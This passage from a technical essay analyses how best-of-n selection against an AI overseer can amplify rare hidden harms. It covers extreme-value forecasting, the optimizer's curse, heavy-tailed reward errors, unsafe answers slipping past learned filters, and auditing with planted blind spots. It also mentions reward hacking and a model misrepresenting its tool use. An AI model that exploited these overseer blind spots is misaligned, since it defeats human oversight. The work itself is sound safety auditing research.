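If three million re-examinations are not feasible, one can try to extrapolate from a few thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known method. It starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query can look safe in one attempt and still have an elicitation probability above zero. Angell and colleagues later found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took its single most likely answer, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 samples.

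For the running example, we can treat a task as the query and a proposed plan as the answer. The base rate is then the average elicitation probability over tasks.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions log S(ψ) is close to a straight line at high scores:

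log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

A least-squares fit to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set gives a and b. One query in n exceeds the score at which log S = −log n, so the forecast highest score among n queries is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, where the slope a is negative. Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast elicitation probability for the worst of n queries.

The straight line means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 4,400, so the factor is about 0.61. If the line continues, one query in 100,000 should have an elicitation probability of at least 4.6%, even though an evaluation with 1,000 queries might well have shown no failure.

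To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for up to 90,000 queries, or 500,000 for one measure, and checked the forecasts against the larger sets. They also tested multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten. The table shows their average errors as factors, converted from a logarithmic scale.

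| Quantity forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, misuse | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries above a threshold, misuse | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one bad answer, misuse | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| Share of queries above a threshold, misaligned actions | 11-fold | 12,500-fold |

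The line is clearly better than the baseline, but its errors are still large. The 47-fold figure is partly due to a minority of very large errors, since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. It also measures error in the probability of one exact sentence, which is usually tiny. When Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key piece of information, the typical error fell to about 1.5-fold, over at most 10,000 queries. The closest match to a base rate is the share of queries above a threshold, so it is reasonable to expect an error of six- to elevenfold under good conditions. Here, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same distribution, and the deployment was at most 1,000 times larger.

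### From more queries to selected plans

Jones and colleagues forecast what happens when a model answers more queries and every answer counts. Under best-of-n, a harmful plan matters only if it is selected, and the forecast contains no information about which plan that will be. It can help estimate the chance that a harmful plan is among the candidates, which is the ceiling from the previous step, but not how close the search comes to that ceiling.

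Selection also breaks the assumption that evaluation and deployment share a distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that even when the KL divergence between the two is small, the gap between their extremes can be arbitrarily large if the deployment is big enough. However, if high risk scores are at most r times as common in deployment as in evaluation, one can allow for the shift by forecasting for a deployment r times as large.

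For best-of-1,000, this ratio is at most 1,000. To cover 10,000 selected plans, an auditor would therefore forecast for ten million unselected ones, the number of candidates the searches draw. Extrapolating from 3,000 re-examined plans to ten million is a 3,300-fold increase, slightly more than Jones and colleagues tested. Schwarzer and Niekum add that even a forecast for this larger number may not exceed the worst case that occurs.

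Their own tests of the original forecast were discouraging. They scored real user prompts marked as toxic by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and forecast from 44 prompts to larger sets. For each of eleven models, the median forecast was too low at some deployment size, and at the worst size it was too low by a factor of between 5 and 246, depending on the model. This is a harsh test, because 44 prompts is a small sample and they report the worst size for each model. With larger samples, Jones and colleagues had underestimated the highest misuse probability only 34% of the time.

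Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three causes. The line is fitted to only ten scores, so it is noisy. The true relationship may also curve away from the line, in either direction. Finally, deployment may contain a rare kind of input that the evaluation set missed, which makes the forecast too low. In one of their constructed tests, deliberately optimized attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts. A random sample of 44 prompts has about a 13% chance of containing at least one attack, and a sample of 891 has about a 94% chance. If the ordinary prompts carry no information about the attacks, no method of fitting the line can correct for a sample that misses them.

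The forecasts can also err in either direction, so a fixed safety margin cannot correct them. On a larger set of toxic or flagged prompts, again scored by offensive first words, the average forecast for a tenfold larger deployment was too low when made from 1,000 prompts, slightly too high from 5,000, and clearly too high from 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its risk scores follow the line more closely, which improved the forecasts in their tests. This training also changes the base policy, so the auditor would have to remeasure the base rate.

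Other work tries to improve the forecast's inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise estimates of individual elicitation probabilities, which could be used in the forecast. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates can predict average and worst-case harm on queries they had not tested. They also find that harmless rewording of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an evaluation set with one wording per task can miss much of the risk.

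Estimates from direct sampling can also be far off. Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later counted 35.2, a 21-fold error. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the test environment and the real one rather than a lack of data.

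### What an error does to the running example

With an illustrative amplification factor of 50, the running example gave 0.5 expected hidden harms among 10,000 selected plans. If the amplification factor stays the same, any error in the base rate makes this estimate wrong by the same factor. If the base rate was underestimated sixfold, which is typical of the better forecasts by Jones and colleagues, the correct expected number is 3. If it was underestimated 21-fold, the number is 10.5.

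Upper limits pass through in the same way. The table assumes that the auditor found no hidden harm and that the second source would have caught any that existed.

| Clean plans re-examined | Upper limit on the base rate | Hidden harms in 10,000 random plans | In 10,000 selected plans, factor 50 | In 10,000 selected plans, worst case for best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 6,300 |
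| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 50 | 950 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 0.5 | 10 |

The last column gives the expected number of searches in which at least one of the 1,000 candidates is harmful. In the first row, this is 63% of searches, so the ceiling after 3,000 clean plans rules out very little.

The amplification factor may not stay the same, however. The base rate combines different harms, and a newly discovered one may be more or less strongly associated with high overseer scores than those already counted. An auditor who learns that the guards' illness is ten times as common as expected should estimate the factor for that illness separately before multiplying.

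Suppose a developer wants no more than one expected hidden harm in 10,000 selected plans. If the developer has checked 30,000 plans and found no harm, it would still need evidence that the search does not raise the chance of harm at all. With three million such plans, it could tolerate an amplification factor of up to 100.

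## Estimating whether the score favours hidden harm

The amplification factor for best-of-1,000 is at most 1,000, but its actual value depends on how harmful plans score compared with the rest. It is 1 if harm is independent of the score, however many candidates the search draws, and below 1 if harmful plans tend to score low.

### The harm rate near the top of the scale

Let h(u) be the share of harmful plans among unselected plans at score percentile u. Since best-of-n multiplies the probability of plans at that percentile by n·uⁿ⁻¹:

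chance of hidden harm in the selected plan = ∫₀¹ h(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same integral, with the true quality of an answer in place of harm. Here, the integral is a weighted average of the harm rate, and for large n nearly all the weight falls near the top of the scale. If several plans tie, each plan's weight is the average of n·uⁿ⁻¹ over the percentiles they share, as *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) shows. For best-of-1,000 without ties, the weight is distributed as follows.

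| Score band | Share of unselected plans | Share of winning plans |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.01% | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| Next 0.09% | 0.09% | 53.7% |
| Next 0.9% | 0.9% | 36.8% |
| Bottom 99% | 99% | 0.004% |

The same result has a form that is easier to picture. Each of the n candidates is harmful with a probability equal to the base rate, and a harmful candidate then has some chance of beating the other n − 1. Therefore:

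amplification factor = n × chance that a harmful candidate wins

A harmful plan that scores like any other wins one search in 1,000, which gives a factor of 1. The earlier illustrative factor of 50 means a harmful plan wins 5% of the searches in which it appears.

The percentile formula uses only the order of the scores. Gui and colleagues point out that stretching or compressing the scale therefore changes nothing. If an overseer becomes equally stricter with every plan, hidden harm does not change unless there is a pass mark that some winners fail to reach.

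### The running example at different correlations

To get numbers, one has to assume something about h(u). A simple assumption is that each plan has a level of harmfulness that nobody observes, that harmfulness and score are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and that a plan carries a hidden harm if its harmfulness exceeds a threshold. For a base rate of one in a million, the threshold is 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. Among plans that score s standard deviations above the mean, the harm rate is then

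1 − Φ((4.75 − ρs) / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Averaging this rate over the distribution of the best of 1,000 scores, by numerical integration, gives the table.

| Correlation ρ | Average score of harmful plans, in standard deviations | Amplification factor | Expected hidden harms in 10,000 selected plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −1.5 | 0.0012 | 0.000012 |
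| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 41 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 207 | 2.1 |

A factor of 50 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32. Even modest correlations matter because the harm is so rare. At ρ = 0.3, the harm rate is 0.3 per million at the median score, 11 per million at the 99th percentile and 30 per million at the 99.9th, which is the region the winning plans come from. A negative correlation of the same size makes hidden harm about 850 times rarer, so getting the sign wrong would matter more than any other error in this table.

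The factor also depends on the base rate. At ρ = 0.3, a harm that occurs in one plan in 1,000 becomes about 14 times as common, compared with 41 times for the one-in-a-million harm. If a common harm and a rare one have the same correlation with the score, an auditor who applies the common harm's factor to the rare one will therefore underestimate how much more common the rare harm becomes. All these figures assume a normal distribution far from its centre, where that assumption is least dependable.

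### Why harmful plans might score high

The best-known argument starts from the fact that a search tends to favour plans that the predictor overrates. In decision analysis, the resulting disappointment is called the "optimizer's curse", and it arises even when the estimates are unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options that all have a true value of zero, where each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is therefore the average disappointment. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) puts the disappointment at about two standard deviations with 30 options. With 1,000 options it would be 3.24.

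Differences in true value reduce the effect, but more slowly than the original paper reported. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler traced some of their figures to a faulty simulation. When the three true values lie one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 first reported, although the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

The curse does not imply that the search favours hidden harm. Suppose the SmartVault's gas plans stop thieves exactly as well as other plans do, and the guards' later illness does not affect the score. Every gas plan is then overrated, and the owner will be badly disappointed whenever one is selected. But gas plans are selected no more often than their share of the candidates would predict, so the amplification factor is 1. The factor exceeds 1 only if something also raises harmful plans' scores.

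Unfamiliar plans could make the score favour hidden harm. A predictor makes larger errors, in both directions, about plans unlike its training data, and it is also most likely to miss the harms of those plans. Suppose that harmful plans have the same average score as other plans but that their scores are spread 1.5 times as widely. Their correlation with the score is zero, but the factor for best-of-1,000 is about 17, because the wider spread puts more of them at the very top. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normally distributed and most variable for the worst options, a hard enough search does worse than random choice. In one of their simulations, this happened with 512 candidates or fewer.

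Muehlhauser's recommended remedy is to model the uncertainty explicitly and use Bayesian methods, which pull uncertain estimates towards the average. This can help against unfamiliar plans, because it moves their scores more than those of other plans. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, though, the adjustment leaves their order, and therefore the amplification factor, unchanged. The overseer would end up with the same plan but a more realistic expectation of it.

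Another argument is that harm can free resources for whatever the overseer scores. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that maximizes a score based on only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. More of any attribute is better but uses up a limited resource. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could raise the score by lowering a missing attribute a little and spending the freed resources on a scored one.

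"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommendation system in which people value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the designers score only the first two, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. Total value eventually falls whichever two attributes they score.

Leaving an attribute out of the score is not always disastrous, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for conditions under which total value must fall below any given level. One condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. The other is that at least one unscored attribute can fall low enough.

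Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds these conditions unsatisfactory. They establish only what would happen if the lower limits were low enough, and the actual limits may not be. In one example, people value happiness and beauty equally, but the score counts only happiness. If they start with two units of each, maximizing happiness removes all the beauty but raises the total from 4 to about 4.25. The conditions also exclude any case where things can get only so bad, although overoptimization seems possible there too. Neth proposes a weaker requirement, that some unscored feature is above its minimum today and that every feasible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. If this holds, maximizing the score eventually leaves people worse off than they started.

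Neth stresses that such results concern the long run and give no rate of decline. The rate matters here because a search that keeps the best of 1,000 plans stops far short of the maximum. The tradeoff still applies to ordinary plans, and a toy calculation indicates its strength. Suppose each plan divides a fixed total at random among 100 features, treating all features alike, and the overseer scores the sum of 50 of them. The score then has a correlation of 0.10 with the shortfall in any one of the other 50. If harm means an extreme shortfall in one such feature, and the quantities are roughly normal, the factor is about 4. The correlation is higher when fewer features share the total. For example, it is 0.58 when the overseer scores two of four features.

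Harm can also be an easy route to a high score, or depend on the same abilities that a high score does. A gas may stop a thief more reliably than a locked door because it is toxic. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe and catastrophe comes from competent pursuit of a wrong objective. They imagine a coding agent in charge of an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a code change accepted, let alone cause serious damage. If this is typical of serious harm, harmful plans are found mainly among the competent minority of plans, which also get most of the high scores. Their theorem assumes an agent that knows its environment and fully maximizes its objective, which is a much stronger search than best-of-1,000.

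*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) provides the closest experimental evidence. It studies systems that select the highest-scoring candidate that passes a learned safety filter. Unsafe answers that pass the filter are similar to hidden harms. Wachi and colleagues separate the chance that the candidates include such an answer from the chance that, if they do, one outranks every safe candidate. In their language-model experiments, the chance of outranking the safe candidates rose with the number of candidates and accounted for the increase in unsafe selections. If the reward model had ranked answers without regard to safety, that chance should have fallen as the number of safe candidates grew. So the reward model favoured the unsafe answers that the filter had missed.

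They also prove that a very accurate filter does not prevent this. If 1% of all outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe output, the search selects one about 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 99% of the time with 500. The number of candidates needed is roughly one divided by the share of such outputs, or about a million for a one-in-a-million harm.

### Why they might not

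Many side effects are unrelated to what the overseer scores. If two gases stop thieves equally well but only one causes illness, the score favours neither. An overseer may also penalize harm without recognizing it, for instance by marking down untested substances or plans with many unexplained steps.

Plans also differ in general quality. A careful planner may both stop the thief and avoid hurting the guards, which lowers the correlation between score and harm. Small differences in general quality can cancel the effect of competition for resources. In the toy calculation with 100 features, if some plans are slightly better at everything and this general quality accounts for 1% of the variance of each feature, the correlation of 0.10 disappears. If it accounts for more than 1%, higher scores indicate less hidden harm.

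The theorems do not show which effect is larger. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a post about work at Dovetail Research, extends the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to scores that include every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. In its example, an agent running a restaurant values both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, yet may sacrifice satisfaction completely. The post notes that its results show that catastrophic scores exist, but not how likely training is to produce one.

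The comments on *Is ELK enough?* include an exchange about why a planner should lean towards harm that the predictor misses. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, and the post is about whether an honest reporter would always reveal where the diamond is. In one of the post's cases, a plan builds a second AI smarter than the predictor. The predictor cannot forecast what the second AI will do but can forecast that the footage will look normal, much as a person can predict losing to Magnus Carlsen at chess without predicting his moves.

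One commenter argued that a separate planner is dangerous because it "knows" why it chose a sequence of actions and the predictor does not, so it might choose a bad sequence that looks good. They compared this to plagiarism, which is easy to commit but hard to detect in the finished text. Another commenter asked what would push the planner to do this if it simply picks the plan that the reporter rates best, and wondered whether the problem was instead a form of Goodhart's curse, in which selection exploits errors in the predictor's own understanding. The first commenter asked in reply where the plans come from, and said that generating N plans and executing the approved one would not remove the objection.

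The second commenter seems to be right about best-of-n when the base policy has no information that the predictor lacks. Selection favours only what raises the score, including the predictor's errors, so it makes harm more common if harm tends to occur alongside higher scores. The first commenter's worry applies to a planner that has information the predictor lacks, because that planner can propose harmful plans more often even before selection. The estimate needs a separate correction for this.

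Existing measurements somewhat support the more optimistic view. Gui and colleagues measured how often answers were correct at each score level, using public sets of 32 answers per prompt across five tasks and a range of learned reward models. The highest-scoring answers were rarely worse than average, and the only exceptions came from code generation. But incorrect answers are far more common than serious hidden harms, and they are failures the reward models were meant to detect. The result makes a general reversal at high scores unlikely, but it doesn't show how the frequency of harms in a blind spot changes with score.

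The arguments on both sides apply to some harms more than others. For a side effect unrelated to the plan's purpose, it is reasonable to start by assuming a correlation near zero. A positive correlation is more plausible for harm that saves effort, or that only a capable plan could cause, and values such as 0.1 and 0.3 are reasonable to test until somebody measures it. Because the factor rises steeply with the correlation, a small group of harms of this second kind can account for most of the total.

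### Measuring the dependence

The ordinary correlation between scores and a yes-or-no record of harm is almost useless for rare harms. At ρ = 0.3 in the running example, it would be only 0.0015, because nearly all plans are harmless whatever their score. The average score of harmful plans is more informative, but it can also mislead. Suppose nine in ten harmful plans are clumsy, with scores spread normally around one standard deviation below the mean, and the other one in ten always score five standard deviations above it. Harmful plans then score below average, and best-of-4 multiplies the rate of harm by about 0.65. But best-of-1,000 multiplies it by 100, because a high-scoring harmful plan is almost always selected when it is among the candidates.

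A test with a few candidates would have made the search look protective. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the true reward of the selected answer changes direction at most once as the search gets stronger. Still, one change can make a test with four candidates misleading about a search with 1,000. Gui and colleagues add that the selected answer's quality can change direction only if average quality also changes direction somewhere along the score scale. An auditor should therefore look for a change in the harm rate near the top of that scale.

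The most direct method is to measure the harm rate in each score band. Scoring a plan usually takes much less work than re-examining it, so the auditor can score a large sample and re-examine mainly the top 1%, which supplies almost all the winners when search picks the best of 1,000 plans. Gui and colleagues use a similar statistic, the average quality of the highest-ranked answers minus the average quality of all answers. They calculate it on one half of the data, use it to decide whether to limit the number of candidates, and check the decision on the other half. The statistic predicted where a limit would help, but only about as well as the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy did. In one of their simulations, however, a score that ranked 83% of pairs correctly still failed among the highest-ranked answers.

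Harm bands work badly when harmful plans are very rare, such as one in a million. The auditor can then plant a blind spot by withholding a feature, as when estimating the base rate, and see how the harmful plans score. This takes far fewer plans, because the factor is n, the number of plans compared, times the chance that a harmful plan wins. If 100 planted plans all score too low to have a realistic chance of beating 999 ordinary ones, their chance of winning is at most about 3% at 95% confidence, so the factor is at most about 30. Under the normal model, ten planted plans that average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean would put the factor between about 12 and 120. Both estimates apply only to harms like the planted ones, and an auditor may write plans that are cruder or more ingenious than those a base policy would propose.

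How an auditor withholds the feature also affects the result. Gui and colleagues used four reward models to score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, with and without the question. Without the question, the answers one model selected got worse once it had more than four candidates to choose from, and at 256 candidates the share of correct answers was six percentage points below its peak. The 1% of answers it scored highest went from better than average to worse than average. But masking the question while keeping the usual input format caused no significant drop. The failure apparently came from the unusual format, not the missing information. An auditor who deletes a field may therefore create a problem that the real blind spot would not cause.

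Bands and planted harms can both miss a small group of harmful plans at the very top of the scale. Gui and colleagues show that if two scores differ only in the top share δ of the scale, the quality of the plans they select under best-of-n can differ by up to 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the full quality range. For best-of-1,000 and the top millionth of plans, this is 0.1%, which equals the entire ceiling in the running example. An auditor who scores 100,000 plans would have about a 90% chance of seeing none from the top millionth.

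An auditor with a dependable second source of truth can run the search and re-examine the winners instead of estimating the dependence. If 30,000 winners are all clean, the chance of hidden harm in a selected plan is at most one in 10,000 at 95% confidence. This meets the target of no more than one expected hidden harm in 10,000 selected plans, without a separate estimate of the base rate or the factor. The base policy has to propose 30 million plans, but the expert re-examines only the 30,000 winners. The result applies only to that search and overseer, and the second source must be able to recognise harm in the very plans that looked best to the overseer.

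## Checking the tails

The amplification factors at different correlations depend on the assumption that score and harmfulness are jointly normal. A search that keeps the best of 1,000 plans takes nearly all its winners from the top 1% of scores, where there is the least data to support that assumption. Amplification in that range depends on how often the overseer makes very large errors and whether the plans it misjudges most are also the harmful ones, neither of which can be inferred from its average error.

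### Same average error, different winners

Write a plan's score as S = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the overseer's error. Suppose that V and X are independent and normal. The variance of S is then the sum of their variances, and the covariance of V with S is just the variance of V. By the usual regression formula, each extra point of score therefore comes with

variance of V / (variance of V + variance of X)

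extra points of true value on average, and the rest is error. The gain from selection splits in proportion to the variances.

If value and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the score has a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of 1,000 plans then scores 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58 above the mean on average, and half of that gain (2.29) is true value, while the other half is error. If the error had a standard deviation of 0.5, the gain in score would be 3.62, and four fifths of it would be true value. The split does not depend on the number of candidates, so searching more plans always finds better ones, though progress is slow.

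Another overseer judges 99 plans in 100 perfectly, overrates one in 200 by ten points and underrates one in 200 by ten points. The standard deviation of its errors is also 1, and the correlation between score and value is the same as before. With ten candidates, the winner's true value averages 1.46, compared with 1.09 for the previous overseer. With 1,000 candidates, about five plans are overrated by ten points, and one of them nearly always wins. The search is then choosing the best of only about five plans, so the winner's true value averages 1.1, compared with 2.29 for the previous overseer.

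With a million candidates, the search would have thousands of equally overrated plans to choose from, and the winner's true value would rise again. This happens only because no error exceeds ten points. If the error is unbounded and its tail is heavy enough, a larger search keeps finding larger errors.

### What a heavy tail does

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−ax) for every a > 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes how heavy-tailed errors affect a system trained to score highly while a penalty keeps its KL divergence from the base policy small.

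Their construction picks a high score t and raises the chance of exceeding it to c/t, leaving the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. Since the added outcomes are all worth more than t, the mean score rises by about c or more. If F(t) is the base policy's chance of exceeding t, the cost is at most about

KL ≈ (c/t) × ln(1/F(t))

With a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t rises.

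Suppose c = 1 and the base chance of exceeding t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of exceeding 100 from one in a million to 1% takes 0.08 nats. Raising the chance of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to 0.1% takes only 0.013 nats, for about the same gain in mean score. With an exponential tail e^(−t), reaching the same 1% and 0.1% chances takes 0.94 and 0.99 nats, so aiming for the higher threshold doesn't help.

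A policy with almost no KL divergence from the base policy behaves almost exactly like it, so its average true value barely changes if true value is light-tailed. The mean score can therefore be arbitrarily high while the plans are almost no better on average. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist for language models scored on their finished text, but note that other policies also score highly and that training may not find these ones.

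Best-of-1,000 cannot carry out this construction, because it can multiply a plan's probability by at most 1,000, and going from one in a million to 1% requires a factor of 10,000. Kwa and colleagues also analyse picking at random among the plans that score above a threshold, which is closer to best-of-n. If the error is independent of value and heavy-tailed, and value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of the selected plans returns to its base level as the threshold rises. (The proof needs a condition slightly stronger than heavy-tailedness.) A very high score could come from a very good plan, a very large error, or a fair amount of both. Under these conditions, a very large error is by far the most likely explanation, and because the error is independent of value, it gives no information about how good the plan is.

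If the error is independent of true value and its tail is light enough, true value keeps rising with the threshold, and it rises without limit if it has no maximum. Gui and colleagues studied values that have a maximum. With normal errors, the selected plan's value approaches that maximum as the search grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off above the average, and with heavy-tailed errors it returns to the average.

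Quality can start falling back toward the average after only a few candidates. In one of their calculations, half of all answers are correct, a correct answer earns one extra point, and the error follows a very heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom. The best number of candidates, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls the hacking threshold, is then only 11. By their formula, adjusted for the accuracy they report, the chance of selecting a correct answer is about 66% with 100 candidates, 58% with 1,000 and 52% with 100,000. A t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom is also heavy-tailed by definition, but in a simulation that used one, with a different spread of values, quality was still rising at 512 candidates. For a search of a given size, whether the tail is formally heavy matters less than how large the errors are at the scores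 the search can reach.

These results concern the benefit of search and bear only indirectly on hidden harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. When a heavy-tailed error is independent of everything else about a plan, an extreme search in effect picks a plan at random. The search's amplification factor is then close to 1, so the error can cancel any protection the search gave but does not by itself favour hidden harm.

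### Why independence is doubtful

The reassuring result for light tails assumes that error and value are independent. Kwa and colleagues say that this assumption seems to be violated in practice, and that intuitive ways of weakening it make the result false. In their counterexample, true value is standard normal. The overseer scores plans perfectly if their value is below −1 or above 1, and adds a normal error with a variance of 4 to the mediocre plans in between. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value. But a plan that scores 6 is far more likely to be a mediocre plan with a large error than a plan truly worth 6, because only about one plan in a billion is that good. Kwa and colleagues say that true value approaches 0 as selection gets harder. The limit should be 1, because the mediocre plans that get very high scores are mostly those with values near 1, but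 in either case true value stops rising.

Kwa and colleagues suspect dependence because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, yet OpenAI researchers had found that true reward declines when a policy is optimized hard against small reward models. Light-tailed, independent errors should not cause that decline. They allow for other explanations, such as heavier-tailed errors in OpenAI's models. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and describes a case in which a lighter tail in the error makes the goal approach zero sooner, the reverse of the usual pattern.

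More direct evidence comes from Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, in mathematics and programming. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. One of the six reward models was largely an exception. If both groups of scores are normal, the correct answers' higher average decides small searches and the incorrect answers' wider spread decides large ones. The changeover comes at roughly

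n ≈ exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

For example, if correct answers score one point higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for incorrect ones, the changeover comes at about 260 candidates. Yano and colleagues describe the formula as a leading-order approximation of the best number.

The same competition can occur between harmful and harmless plans. Suppose the rare harmful plans score one standard deviation lower than harmless ones on average, but their scores are spread 1.5 times as widely. Best-of-4 then cuts hidden harm to about half the base rate, while best-of-1,000 raises it to about 2.8 times the base rate. All the distributions here are normal, so a test for heavy tails would not detect the problem.

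### When harm and score share their extremes

The jointly normal model also understates the risk that plans with extreme scores will be extremely harmful. Under that model, unless score and harmfulness are perfectly correlated, the share of extreme-scoring plans that are equally extreme in harmfulness shrinks towards zero as the cut-off rises. Real plans may not behave this way, because some are unusual in every respect. A plan that uses a new gas in an untried way could get a very high or a very low score from the SmartVault's overseer, and it could also be exceptionally harmful.

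One way to represent this is to draw each plan's score and harmfulness from the jointly normal model, then multiply both by the same random factor, so that a few plans become extreme in both. A suitable factor gives a joint Student's t distribution, in which fewer degrees of freedom mean a stronger shared factor. The table shows approximate amplification factors for best-of-1,000 and a base rate of one in a million.

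| Correlation | Jointly normal | Shared factor, ten degrees of freedom | Shared factor, three degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 110 | 425 |
| 0.3 | 41 | 350 | 650 |

In the running example, a correlation of 0.3 gave an expected 0.41 hidden harms among 10,000 selected plans. With the milder shared factor, the same correlation gives 3.5, and even zero correlation gives 1.1. A correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence that search is harmless.

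The cause is the link between score and harm, not a heavy tail in the scores. Best-of-n selects the same plan if the scores are rescaled without changing their order, so every factor in the table would stay the same even if the scores followed a bell curve.

For the same reason, squeezing the scores into a limited range does not help under best-of-n unless it creates ties. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart in training, where the size of the reward matters, but it can also remove incentives the developer wants. For example, a stock-trading agent should be rewarded by its profit, and if the developer clips that reward, the agent has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

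A realistic strength for the shared factor is hard to estimate. With ten degrees of freedom, harmful plans' scores are about three times as spread out as other plans' scores. An auditor could detect a difference this large by planting a few dozen harmful plans and comparing the spread of their scores, not only the average, with other plans'. A smaller difference could still matter but would take more planted plans to detect.

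### What tests of reward models have found

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They looked at scores for 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences that Llama 7B-chat generated.

They used quantile plots, which plot the sorted scores against the values expected from a known distribution. Scores from that distribution form a straight line. When the known distribution is exponential, a heavier upper tail makes the line steepen toward the top, and a lighter one makes it flatten. They also used the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of each of the k highest scores to the (k+1)th highest. If the chance of exceeding x falls like x^(−α), the estimate should settle near 1/α over a range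 of k.

The Pythia model's scores for random text looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for text generated by Llama. The Hill estimate for Starling's scores on the Llama text did not settle, so it gave no sign of a heavy tail. Starling's scores for random text were harder to interpret. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, one outlier was separate from the rest on the exponential plot, and the Hill estimate was around 0.20 for the higher values. Taken at face value, 0.20 means α = 5, which would matter because errors with α = 6 already made quality decline within 512 candidates in the simulations by Gui and colleagues. But the estimate fluctuated, and a realistic base policy doesn't write random tokens.

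Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an optimizer that searches for token sequences with high rewards. The best one scored only about 2.6 points above Llama's average, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain 0.026 points on average. If scores are normal, the same divergence could raise the average score by about five standard deviations. The optimizer therefore found nothing like the enormous rewards at low divergence that the heavy-tail construction requires. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the reward models are consistent with light tails, but they did not search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

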